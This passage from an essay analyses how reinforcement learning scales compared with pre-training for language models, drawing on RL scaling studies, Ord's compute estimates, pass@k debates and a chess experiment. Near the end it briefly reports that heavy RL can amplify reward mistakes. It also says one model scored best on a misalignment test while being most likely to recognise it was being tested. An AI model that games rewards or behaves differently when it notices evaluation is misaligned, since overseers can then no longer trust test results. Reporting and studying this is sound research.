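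As DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the model reconsidered its steps and tried alternative approaches more often, and at one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum solution length to about 65,000 tokens at step 8,200, both solution length and scores jumped. The finished R1 still sometimes reasoned at excessive length about simple questions.

### One bit per attempt

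Long solutions also increase the compute RL needs, because the model gets less information per token. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord compares the information available to a model in pre-training and in RL. In pre-training, the training text provides the correct token at every position. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model generates thousands of tokens and then receives at most one bit of information about whether it succeeded.

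| Training | Most the model can learn, in bits per token |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, at the very start | about 16 |
| Pre-training, once the model knows how common each token is | about 11 |
| Pre-training, for most of the run | about 3 |
| RL with attempts of 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 |
| RL with attempts of a million tokens | 0.000001 |

The first figure is the number of bits needed to pick one token from a list of 50,000 to 100,000. The figure of 10,000 tokens is typical of early reasoning models. The first version of R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem, and a version from May 2025 used about 23,000. Ord guesses that software tasks that take a person an hour or more use a million tokens. By these figures, RL provides between 30,000 and 3 million times less information per token than most of pre-training.

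Each attempt provides at most one bit, and only when the model succeeds half the time does RL get that much. At R1-Zero's starting success rate on the AIME, an attempt would provide about 0.6 bits. At a success rate of 99%, it provides 0.08 bits, so making a good model highly reliable is especially slow. The correctness rewards for R1-Zero's 5.3 million solutions contained at most 5.3 million bits, or two-thirds of a megabyte.

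Ord stresses that these numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and the true gap may be much smaller. Much of the information in pre-training data is useless, such as the exact wording of a forum comment. The Chinchilla results allow a rough correction. Chinchilla's loss was about 2.8 bits per token, of which only about 0.2 bits was reducible according to the corrected formula. If only the reducible part counts, pre-training's advantage over RL with 10,000-token attempts shrinks from 30,000-fold to about 2,000-fold. The bit from each RL attempt is also partly noise, since a model can succeed by luck.

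A bit of information about whether an attempt succeeded may also improve a model far more than a bit about how text is worded. Choosing the best of a million possible strategies takes only about 20 bits. If a base model can already carry out the steps of a proof but rarely puts them together well, a small amount of information could improve its results enormously. This explanation fits the rise in AIME scores from 12% to 74% between two models that OpenAI announced four months apart.

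Developers can also give partial rewards. A program that reports how many of ten tests a piece of code passed conveys up to 3.5 bits instead of one. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits per attempt, even from a very detailed score. That would still leave a wide gap with pre-training on million-token tasks.

For some tasks, pre-training has no human text to imitate. Nobody has written out the solution to an unsolved problem or recorded every step of a month-long engineering project. RL may be the best available way to learn such work, even if it is inefficient. RL has also passed the human level without slowing down, as it did in DeepMind's Go programs.

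### An S-curve with a ceiling

The information argument suggests that RL is inefficient but doesn't predict how its gains grow with compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured this directly, mainly on a model with 8 billion parameters. The whole study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one AI chip, and the longest run took 100,000. They set aside 1,000 of about 53,000 mathematics problems, and after every 100 training steps they had the model attempt each of these 16 times. The average success rate *R* followed an S-shaped curve:

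*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / [1 + (*C*ₘ / *C*)^*B*].

*R*₀ is the starting success rate, *A* is the ceiling that the rate approaches with unlimited compute, *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. The table uses invented values, with a start of 25%, a ceiling of 65%, a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours and *B* equal to 1:

| GPU-hours | Success rate | Gain from the last fourfold increase |
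|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33% | – |
| 4,000 | 45% | 12 points |
| 16,000 | 57% | 12 points |
| 64,000 | 63% | 6 points |
| 256,000 | 64% | 2 points |

In the middle of the curve, each fourfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. A developer who saw only that part might expect the trend to continue to 100%.

The curve predicted long runs well. When fitted to the first 50,000 hours of the longest run, it closely matched the next 50,000 and predicted a ceiling of 64.5%. A power law fitted to the same points predicted a ceiling of 100%, which was clearly wrong.

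The ceiling depends on the training method. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. It reduced rounding errors that had made the copies of the model that wrote solutions give slightly different results from the copies that trained on those solutions. Allowing longer reasoning slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling, as did using larger batches of problems. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a laboratory that compares methods only in short runs could easily choose the wrong one.

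A larger model also had a much higher ceiling. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute the smaller model used. The ceiling is therefore specific to a model, a training method and a set of problems, and a developer who reaches it can change any of them.

### A power law in the failure rate

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied how the gains depend on model size. They trained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. What they call test loss is the share of problems a model gets wrong, not its surprise at the next token. For a given model, this failure rate *F* fell as a power of compute:

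log *F* = −*k* × log *C* + constant, where *k* = *K* / (1 + *N*₀ / *N*).

The exponent *k* measures how efficiently a model learns. It grows with model size *N* but can never exceed *K*. One fit to the base models gave *K* = 0.135 and *N*₀ = 13.1 billion parameters, which implies these values:

| Parameters | Exponent *k* | Fall in failure rate from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 1% |
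| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10% |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20% |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23% |
| No limit | 0.135 | 27% |

The smallest model learned almost nothing, while the largest two learned at similar rates. With little compute, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion one, since a smaller model gets more training steps from the same compute. A fit to models of up to 32 billion parameters predicted well how fast the largest model learned, and the same kind of formula fitted Meta's Llama 3 models.

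In reinforcement learning, models could reuse problems far more often than pre-training can reuse text. With the total amount of training fixed, repeating a smaller set of problems up to 25 times did no significant harm, but repeating it 100 times led to overfitting. Models probably tolerate more repetition here because they write new solutions each time they return to a problem, so they don't train on the same text again.

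The largest base model ended with a success rate of 61%. If the formula holds, cutting its failure rate from 39% to 10% would take about 160,000 times as much RL compute.

Tan and colleagues found no ceiling, but their result doesn't necessarily contradict the S-curve, because the middle of an S-curve can look like a power law. A short stretch of the Chinchilla curve similarly looked like a law with no floor. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues fit an alternative formula in which the failure rate approaches a floor along an S-shaped curve, and it also matches the data well. They limited solutions to about 4,000 tokens, far fewer than R1 used, so the study may miss much of what long reasoning can add.

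### Scaling laws in two video games

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained small networks from scratch to play two games, Starpilot and Craftax, without any language model. Both games generate new levels automatically, so a network can't simply memorise them.

As in the Chinchilla experiments, they fixed the compute and varied the size of the network to find the best result. The best size grew as *C*^0.44 in Starpilot and *C*^0.43 in Craftax, which implies that the amount of play should grow as about *C*^0.56 and *C*^0.57. This is close to the equal split that DeepMind found for text. The best batch size also followed a power law, with exponents of 0.39 and 0.26.

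Average game scores were hard to extrapolate, so the researchers compared networks in pairs. The network with the higher score on a level won that level, and the researchers used these results to give each network an Elo rating, as in chess. The rating rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute. A network trained with ten times the compute of another would therefore beat it on nearly 80% of levels.

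They fitted these laws to runs of up to 10^17 FLOP and then trained one network for each game with 10^19 FLOP. Both networks ended about 80 points below the prediction. Even so, the Craftax network reached 54.0% on the game's standard benchmark, up from a previous best of 20.6%, though it played more than 30 times as many frames.

In Craftax, RL also departed from a smooth law. Over one range of compute, the best network size shrank as compute grew. The networks had first learned to fight enemies, then learned to enter a dungeon, which earned more, and stopped fighting. Replacing one skill with another took less capacity than adding one. Zheng and colleagues doubt that any single law covers every RL task, because the effect depends on how each game gives out rewards.

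### Why success rates and loss are hard to compare

The ceiling on RL and the long power law of pre-training describe different measures, success rate and loss, so comparing them doesn't show that only pre-training keeps improving. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so it has to flatten eventually, whatever is happening inside the model. In the earlier example of a ten-step task, success followed an S-curve even though the loss on each step halved with every tenfold increase in compute.

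The ceiling also depends on the problems. If a third of them are too hard for a model to solve within its token limit, the ceiling will be near 67%, and adding easy problems would raise it without making the model any better. An Elo rating has the opposite defect: it can rise forever, because it only compares networks with one another.

The experiments also differ in what they scale. Khatri's team kept the model and the set of problems fixed and used extra compute to repeat the same problems, whereas pre-training scaling laws describe what happens when developers enlarge the model and the data together. It is fairer to compare the S-curve with a single pre-training run, which also levels off. In Kaplan's 2020 formula, the loss in such a run approaches a limit set by the model's size and can fall below it only if the model grows.

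A proper comparison would increase model size, the number of training problems and RL compute together, and measure success on the same set of tasks throughout. Khatri and colleagues say a natural next step is a scaling law covering pre-training compute, model size and RL data.

### Whether the gains spread to other tasks

The information argument may matter more for general intelligence, which requires broad ability, than for any single skill. Ord suspects that RL teaches a model its training tasks in depth but adds little elsewhere. His main precedent is DeepMind's game-playing systems. Training on one Atari game usually made it harder for a system to learn another, and a program that was superhuman at Go couldn't play noughts and crosses. Pre-training, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that developers never had in mind, so a higher score in one subject usually came with gains in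 many others.

Tan's team found that RL on mathematics improved scores on other mathematics tests, from school arithmetic to the AIME, but hardly changed scores on programming and science. Some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

Larger systems have had more encouraging results. o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and R1-Zero scored 76% on graduate-level science questions after training on mathematics, code and logic. OpenAI didn't disclose which tasks it had trained o1 on, so o1 may have been trained directly on some of the 54 subjects. Careful step-by-step reasoning also helps in most exams, so a model could improve in many subjects without learning anything new about them.

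### Inference compute

RL also made it worthwhile to spend more compute on each answer. A model can reason for longer, or it can produce many answers and select one. o1 solved 74% of the AIME problems with a single answer to each. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and picking the best of 1,000 with a learned scoring program raised it to 93%. A version of o1 scored 213 points on the programming problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with 50 submissions per problem, the same limit contestants have. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

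The developer pays for training once but for inference with every answer. Training GPT-3 took as much compute as processing 900 billion tokens at inference. Inference would therefore use as much compute as training after 1.8 billion answers of 500 tokens each, or after 60 million answers with 15,000 tokens of reasoning each.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues that most of the early gains from reinforcement learning (RL) came from letting models reason at greater length. He compares Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet with 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model, which probably had the same base model. With the same number of tokens, the reasoning model did only slightly better. But it could also make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, which produced a much larger gain. RL had added perhaps 1% to the cost of training such models, but using them at full strength made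 them about 30 times as expensive to run.

### Ord's estimate of 10,000 to 100

Ord then asked how much RL compute would buy the same improvement as a given increase in inference compute. He read the answer from charts that OpenAI had published for o1 and o3:

| Chart | Increase in compute | Change in AIME score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference compute | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 |
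| o1, RL compute | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 17 |
| o1 and o3, RL compute | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 16 |

On a logarithmic compute scale, scores rise about half as steeply with RL compute as with inference compute. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes 100 times the inference compute or about 10,000 times the RL compute. Ten times the RL compute improves scores about as much as three times the inference compute.

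To check this, Ord compared whole models. o3 was trained with about ten times as much RL as o1 and matched its scores with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts. On two other tests, GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third of the tokens. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but OpenAI hasn't said how much RL it used to train GPT-5, so the second comparison is weak support.

Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the last. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggest that such an increase improves performance about as much as using 1,000 times the inference compute. If RL compute must grow by twice as many factors of ten as inference compute for the same gain, matching one GPT generation would take a million times as much RL compute. Ord calculates that for xAI's Grok 4, this would mean replacing each of the 200,000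 chips used to train it with five data centres of 200,000 chips, and using five years of the world's electricity.

The estimate of 10,000 is a reasonable reading of the charts, but it is based mainly on one exam and one company's methods. OpenAI removed the absolute amounts of compute from the original charts. The slopes apply only to the middle of the curves, where scores rise steadily, and can't hold near 0% or 100%.

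The figure of a million is much less certain because small changes in the assumptions alter it greatly. If RL needed 1.5 times as many factors of ten as inference, instead of twice as many, it would be about 30,000. If 100 times the pre-training compute gave the same gain as only 100 times the inference compute, it would be 10,000.

Treating the two kinds of compute as interchangeable also hides what RL does. OpenAI's appendix shows that GPT-4o solved 9% of AIME problems with single answers and 13% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, still far below o1's 74%. RL evidently raised the level that further inference could reach, so a developer can't simply skip RL and let an older model think for longer. Ord accepts that RL makes longer reasoning useful, but argues that customers then have to pay for it every time.

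It is also unclear whether the poor slope is permanent. Low information per token can't explain it alone, because a method that was always 10,000 times less efficient would shift the curve sideways without making it flatter. Another possible cause is that solutions get longer during training. If their length increases in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows as the square of the steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps, which halves the slope on a logarithmic chart. Limiting the length of solutions, or adding better problems so that models don't overfit to old ones, might then restore part of the slope. The S-curve experiments also found large differences between methods, so slopes measured in 2024 and 2025 may not apply to later models.

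Ord expected 10 or 100 times more RL to bring another jump or two in reasoning, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". Models have improved a great deal since he wrote this in November 2025, but OpenAI's base models also improved rapidly over the same period, so we can't tell from that progress whether he was right about RL.

### RL's share of training compute

Developers used little compute for RL at first. Training R1-Zero with RL took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute, according to Khatri and colleagues. They report that OpenAI then increased RL compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Ord interprets a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 as showing that xAI used about as much compute for RL as for pre-training. In November 2025, he thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had nearly reached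 that level.

Starting from R1-Zero's share, one can work out what each further tenfold increase in RL would add to the total cost of training, with pre-training held fixed:

| RL compute, relative to pre-training | Total training compute, relative to pre-training | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0375 | 1.04 | – |
| 0.375 | 1.38 | 1.3 times |
| 3.75 | 4.75 | 3.5 times |
| 37.5 | 38.5 | 8.1 times |

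The first tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total training cost by a third. By Ord's rule, it brings the same benefit as using three times as much inference on every answer, so it is very good value for a company with many customers. The third tenfold increase brings the same benefit but multiplies the total training cost by eight. Ord estimates that RL compute could grow perhaps a millionfold by late 2025 while at most doubling the total cost, but no company could afford another increase of that size.

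These shares also depend on whether compute is measured in chip-hours or FLOP. In most of the runs by Khatri's team, 64 of 80 chips wrote solutions and 16 trained the model on them. By the usual rule, writing a token takes 2*N* operations and training on it takes 6*N*, so writing accounts for about a quarter of the arithmetic, but it occupied 80% of the chips. Writing is slow because a model has to finish each token before it can start the next. A share measured in chip-hours, like R1-Zero's, can therefore be considerably larger than it would be in FLOP. Chip-hours are the better guide to cost, and once RL uses as many of them as pre-training does, a company can expand one only by cutting the other or buying more chips.

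## Pre-training or reinforcement learning

How a company should divide its compute between pre-training and RL depends partly on what RL does to a model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that if RL mostly makes a model more reliable at things its base model can already do, extra compute should go into better base models. If RL can discover new abilities, more of the compute should go to RL.

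### Success within many attempts

Researchers usually study this with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. With *k* = 1, it measures how reliable a model is, while with *k* in the hundreds, it comes closer to measuring which problems the model can solve at all.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and often overtook them.

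In a hypothetical example, a base model solves each of 100 problems in 1% of its attempts. RL then raises the success rate to 50% on 80 of the problems but lowers it to zero on the other 20.

| Attempts per problem | Problems the base model solves | Problems the RL model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40% |
| 16 | 15% | 80% |
| 256 | 92% | 80% |

Anyone who needs one good answer would prefer the RL model, but it solves no problems that the base model couldn't, and it can no longer solve 20 that the base model could. RL strengthens whichever approaches succeed early in training, so the model's attempts become less varied. It also can't teach the model to solve a problem it never gets right, because a group of attempts that are all wrong gives no training signal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard RL therefore tends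 to stay within the base model's limits.

High values of *k* can make a base model look more capable than it is. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has a 63% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,000 attempts. A language model also gives every possible text some probability, however small, so whether a solution was "already there" is a matter of degree.

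### Evidence that RL adds abilities

Other teams have found gains that remain even when models get many attempts at each problem. Nvidia researchers reported in 2025 that a small model trained with ProRL, a method that runs RL for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks, solved some problems that its base model failed on every attempt. Yuan and colleagues found that RL can combine skills from pre-training into new ones. Sun and colleagues saw sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others.

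*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that RL improves the small steps a model can already do some of the time, which lets the model complete long chains of them. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost never be enough. If RL on shorter problems raises the accuracy of each step to 90%, the model solves the long problem 12% of the time. This explanation makes the two sides seem closer, because RL adds no new steps but lets the model produce a full solution that the base model practically never would.

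The choice of training problems matters a great deal, because a model that starts with easier problems may later occasionally solve harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* proposes training in this order to extend the base model's limits.

The dispute was still open in October 2026, when *What RL Brings to Reasoning* compared several of the explanations on one RL model and a set of hard competition problems. According to its subtitle, RL contributes "a few decisions the base model would not make".

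### A chess experiment that varied both stages

Most studies of RL start from a single base model, so they can't show how a better base model would change the result. In July 2026, Shen and colleagues published a study that varied both pre-training and RL. They used chess because repeating the experiment many times with large language models would be too expensive, whereas small models can learn chess and a program can check every move.

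The chess models had between 5 million and 1 billion parameters. In pre-training, they learned to predict the next token in records of human games from the website Lichess. Each move takes four tokens from a vocabulary of 81. The models then learned to reason from examples that list several possible continuations of a game before choosing one. Finally, they trained on chess puzzles through RL with GRPO, receiving a reward of 1 for finding every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

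The researchers ran 36 combinations of pre-training and RL and fitted this law to the results:

*R* = *f*(*L*) + *g*(*N*, *D*) × (log₁₀ *C*_RL − log₁₀ *C*_ref).

*R* is the share of puzzles a model solves on the first attempt, *L* is its pre-training loss, and *C*_RL is the compute spent on RL. *C*_ref is a reference amount of RL compute, fixed at 10^20 FLOP. The function *f* gives *R* when *C*_RL equals *C*_ref, and *g* gives the gain in *R* from each tenfold increase in *C*_RL.

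Pre-training helps through both functions. Models with a lower pre-training loss scored higher after RL, and the rank correlation between loss and score strengthened from 0.93 at 10^16 FLOP of RL to 0.99 at 10^20. Models that had seen more pre-training tokens also improved faster during RL, while model size had a weaker effect on the rate of improvement. A well pre-trained model can therefore extend its lead over a less well pre-trained one as both get more RL.

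Under the law, scores rise linearly with the logarithm of RL compute. Shen and colleagues derived it as an approximation to the early part of the S-curve that Khatri's team had found, because most of their runs ended well before the plateau.

They then used the law to search for the best way to split a budget between pre-training and RL. The best share for RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. In real runs of the smallest model compared, which had 20 million parameters, the RL share that gave the best results rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. RL helped little when a model had too little pre-training, but once the base model was good enough, further pre-training brought smaller gains. Within the pre-training budget, the best amount of data stayed close to the Chinchilla rule.

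These shares hold for success on the first attempt. With 16 attempts, RL barely improved the larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse, and more pre-training was often the better use of compute. These findings agree with the results of Yue's team.

### What RL did to the moves

The chess experiments also showed which moves RL made more likely. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that already had a high probability. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. But it also strengthened wrong moves that had been likely from the start, which explains why the score with many attempts hardly rose.

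With RL, models considered better moves in their reasoning and examined more alternatives at each point. But they did not look further ahead, and they still struggled with continuations of more than five moves. If RL on language models has the same weakness, it would matter most on long projects.

Shen and colleagues checked their law on text with a 1-billion-parameter model trained mostly on mathematical web pages. They saved 14 versions of the model, after between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of training, and gave each the same RL training. Again, a lower loss predicted a higher score after RL, and versions with more pre-training improved faster. This makes the general pattern more credible, but not the exact shares. Reasoning in chess, unlike in most intellectual work, doesn't depend on knowledge of the world, and every puzzle in the study had a single correct solution.

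### Where the next unit of compute does most good

The best split follows from how steeply scores rise with each kind of compute. Let *p* be the gain from ten times the pre-training compute and *g* the gain from ten times the RL compute. One more unit of compute then adds an amount proportional to *p*/*C*_pre if it goes to pre-training and to *g*/*C*_RL if it goes to RL. At the best split the two are equal, so RL's share of the total is

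*g* / (*g* + *p*).

At a share of 20%, a tenfold increase in pre-training compute brings four times the gain of a tenfold increase in RL compute, and at 28% it brings 2.6 times the gain.

Ord estimates that a millionfold increase in RL matches a hundredfold increase in pre-training, which implies a ratio of three. The best share for RL would then be 25%, in the middle of the range from the chess study. The agreement may be a coincidence, since Ord's figure comes from a few benchmark charts and could easily be wrong. With a ratio of two, the share would be 33%. Even if RL scales as poorly as Ord thinks, it should still get a substantial part of the budget.

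With a ratio of three, the value of further RL depends heavily on how much a developer has already done:

| RL compute, relative to pre-training | Gain from one more unit of RL, relative to one more unit of pre-training |
|---|---|
| 0.0375 (DeepSeek's R1-Zero) | 8.9 times |
| 0.1 | 3.3 times |
| 0.33 | equal |
| 1 (Grok 4, on Ord's reading) | one-third |

This could explain much of the recent history without any change in how well either method works. Developers who had done almost no RL could gain far more from it than from a larger base model. Once they were using similar amounts of compute for both, extra compute helped more in pre-training. The table is based on straight lines on a logarithmic scale, which can fit only part of each curve.

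The formula gives RL's share of whichever resource is scarce. Shen and colleagues counted FLOP, but a company short of chips should apply it to chip-hours, and RL would then account for a much smaller share of the FLOP.

### Training that mixes the stages

Developers don't have to finish pre-training before they start RL. *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, a June 2025 paper by Dong and colleagues, turns next-token prediction into an RL task. The model reasons before it predicts the next token of ordinary text and receives a reward if the prediction is right. This would let RL use all available text instead of only problems with known answers. Predictions became more accurate with more compute, but the team started from a model that could already reason, so the method has not replaced ordinary pre-training.

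The amount of compute required is a serious obstacle. If the model writes eight attempts of 1,000 tokens for every token it predicts, each token of text takes about 10,000 times as much compute as in ordinary pre-training. Dong and colleagues reduced the compute by skipping tokens that are easy to predict without reasoning.

Bansal and colleagues (2026) instead studied RL on versions of a model saved partway through pre-training. The chess results suggest that starting RL too early wastes compute, because weakly trained models gained little from it. Shen and colleagues propose alternating between the two, returning to pre-training whenever it would help more than further RL. Nobody has yet shown that alternating works better at the scale of a frontier model.

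### How much ability rises at a fixed loss

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, allow an outside check on how much each stage contributes. On 30 November 2026, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, published an analysis of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. They had between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. He measured the losses of their base models on recent text, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a formula of the form

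score = *a* + *b* × loss + *c* × date,

where the score is the finished model's result on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The constant *c*, which is the yearly gain among models whose base models have equal loss, came to 6.9 points, with a range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year in total. Models at a fixed loss therefore improved 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35% to 75%.

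The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages, on code or on a mixture of other texts. This weakens one objection to OpenAI's chart, which is that testing only on code would exaggerate recent progress in pre-training. However, OpenAI's models might still behave differently.

The 52% covers everything that improved with time and didn't lower the loss, including fine-tuning on examples, longer reasoning and training on the outputs of stronger models. It therefore doesn't show that post-training produced half the progress and pre-training the other half. The two stages also reinforce each other. If a better base model makes RL more effective, as in the chess study, part of the gain depends on both stages and there is no unique way to divide it between them.

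Ivanov himself doubts whether the figure carries over to closed models, because their developers have larger RL budgets and unpublished methods. If a limit on loss forced companies to put all their effort into other methods, those methods might also improve faster.

Anthropic's published scores give a rough comparison. OpenAI's models rose by 49 points on Anthropic's version of the index from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, and 22 of those points, or about 45%, came between GPT-4o and o3, when the loss hardly changed. Since post-training presumably also contributed to the later gains, 45% is more likely to underestimate its share than to overestimate it. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, and their scores rose from 130 to 140.5 in eight months, according to 凤凰网. Both sequences include a company's first reasoning models, whereas Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models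 and so leaves out that initial jump.

More recent models show gains of both kinds. An internal Anthropic model from August 2026 and the released Fable 5.2 had almost the same loss, but Fable 5.2 scored 3.6 points higher. Anthropic's internal model from November had a clearly lower loss than Fable 5.2 and scored another 6.9 points higher. Anthropic hasn't said how much RL each model received, so outsiders can't tell how much of the last gain came from the better base model.

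### Whether pre-training creates the intelligence

In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki argues for pre-training on the grounds that surprising new capabilities emerge mainly "by progress on compression". RL and other methods then put those capabilities to use. The chess law supports part of this argument, since the base model's loss predicted the final score better as the models received more RL. If RL made the starting point irrelevant, the correlation should have weakened.

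The gains at fixed loss are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the view. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 to RL. One can call this "harnessing" intelligence that GPT-4o's base model already had. But "harnessing" then includes going from solving 12% of AIME problems to solving most of them, an improvement that a forecaster who tracked only the loss would have missed.

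Kaplan gives a different reason to prefer a stronger base model. He thinks better base models generalise better from alignment training, while heavy RL can amplify any mistake in how a task gives out rewards. Anthropic runs thousands of RL tasks, any of which could contain such a mistake. It post-trained four models at about the same time and gave each an automated test for misaligned behaviour, on which lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports that Kaplan considers this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

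### Whether returns have declined

Ord argues that RL and longer reasoning produced most of the gains of 2024 and 2025 but can't keep doing so at an affordable price. OpenAI's losses strongly support the first claim, though only for OpenAI. The second depends on slopes that better methods could change. The table above suggests a milder conclusion, that the early RL gains that took little compute are over and developers should now scale pre-training and RL together.

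Raschka and others hold that pre-training never stopped working and that its apparent plateau came from a pause in scaling. The rapid fall in loss during 2026 makes it hard to argue that pre-training had reached a limit. But without compute figures, this fall doesn't show that extra compute still helps as much as it used to, and GPT-4.5's loss suggests that it may not.

Kaplan thinks better algorithms have contributed so much that a company might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on a single training run. Compute would still perhaps be the most important resource, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. If he is right, the best use of the next unit of compute may be to test a new training method on small models. Neither the chess law nor Ivanov's regression includes that option.

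### Whether RL will broaden as pre-training did

Some people expect RL to repeat the history of pre-training. Early language models learned from narrow collections of text and generalised poorly, but later ones learned from most of the web and picked up abilities nobody had trained them for. Amodei has made this comparison in interviews. A reader's reply to Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, similarly argues that enough varied RL tasks might teach models to act in new situations, much as pre-training gave them common sense.

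The evidence so far is mixed. Tan's team saw narrow gains from training on a single subject, which is little evidence of what training on thousands of different tasks would do, and o1's broader gains came from an undisclosed set of tasks. No public experiment has steadily increased the variety of RL tasks and measured success on kinds of work left out of the training.

David Silver and Richard Sutton go further in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), arguing that systems should learn mainly by acting and observing the results instead of imitating people. Their best precedent is AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi entirely by playing itself and became stronger than programs that had started from human games. Learning without human examples is not yet practical for language models. A typical chess position has a few dozen legal moves, while a model that picked tokens at random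 from a list of 50,000 would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^47 attempts. It would almost never earn a reward, so RL starts from a pre-trained model that can already produce some correct answers.

### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, thinks both methods leave out an essential human ability, which is to learn a job while doing it, from a few examples and a colleague's comments. AI companies instead buy or build RL tasks that teach models to use a web browser or make a financial model in Excel. Patel sees this as a sign that the companies don't expect their models to pick up such skills by themselves. He cites Beren Millidge, who compares the billions of dollars spent on experts' questions and worked answers to the expert systems of earlier decades, when programmers wrote experts' knowledge into software by hand.

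One of Patel's examples is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that this was a standard image-classification problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel replies that a job contains hundreds of small tasks like this, which vary between laboratories and from day to day, so training separately for each would not be worthwhile. Ilya Sutskever has made the related complaint that models generalise far worse than people.

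Patel also objects that people use the reliability of pre-training's scaling laws to justify optimism about RL, for which he knew of no well-fitted public trend. His claim about RL was a little too strong even in December 2025, since Khatri's team had published its S-curve two months earlier, and Shen's team has since linked pre-training and RL in one law. But these studies cover mathematics and chess, and we can't infer from a smooth curve on such problems how quickly a model would learn an unfamiliar job.

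Patel's broader argument is that models will either soon learn on the job, which would make this specialised training pointless, or they won't, in which case general intelligence is not near. This leaves out some possibilities. Teaching a common skill once during training is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately, as Patel partly concedes. The reader who replied to him adds that a model might learn a new job from notes and examples in its context, without any change to its parameters. Thousands of copies could also collect experience for a shared model, which might then learn a job sooner than a person would, even if it needed a thousand times as much data. The reader admits that this wouldn't work for tasks that nobody can practise a thousand times, such as winning a war.

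These replies are proposals for how scaled-up training might make up for slow learning, and the studies of pre-training and RL don't test them. Researchers could test them by giving successive models the same unfamiliar job, measuring how much experience each one needs to do it well, and checking whether that amount falls more with better pre-training or with more varied RL.

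## Forecasts of general intelligence built on scaling

Scaling laws don't specify how much compute general intelligence requires, so forecasters who use them to predict when it will arrive have to estimate that number separately. Since 2020, they have based their estimates on the human brain, on how much text a model can write before a reader notices that a machine wrote it, and on comparisons between models and schoolchildren. Enough time has now passed to compare their forecasts with events.

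### The scaling hypothesis

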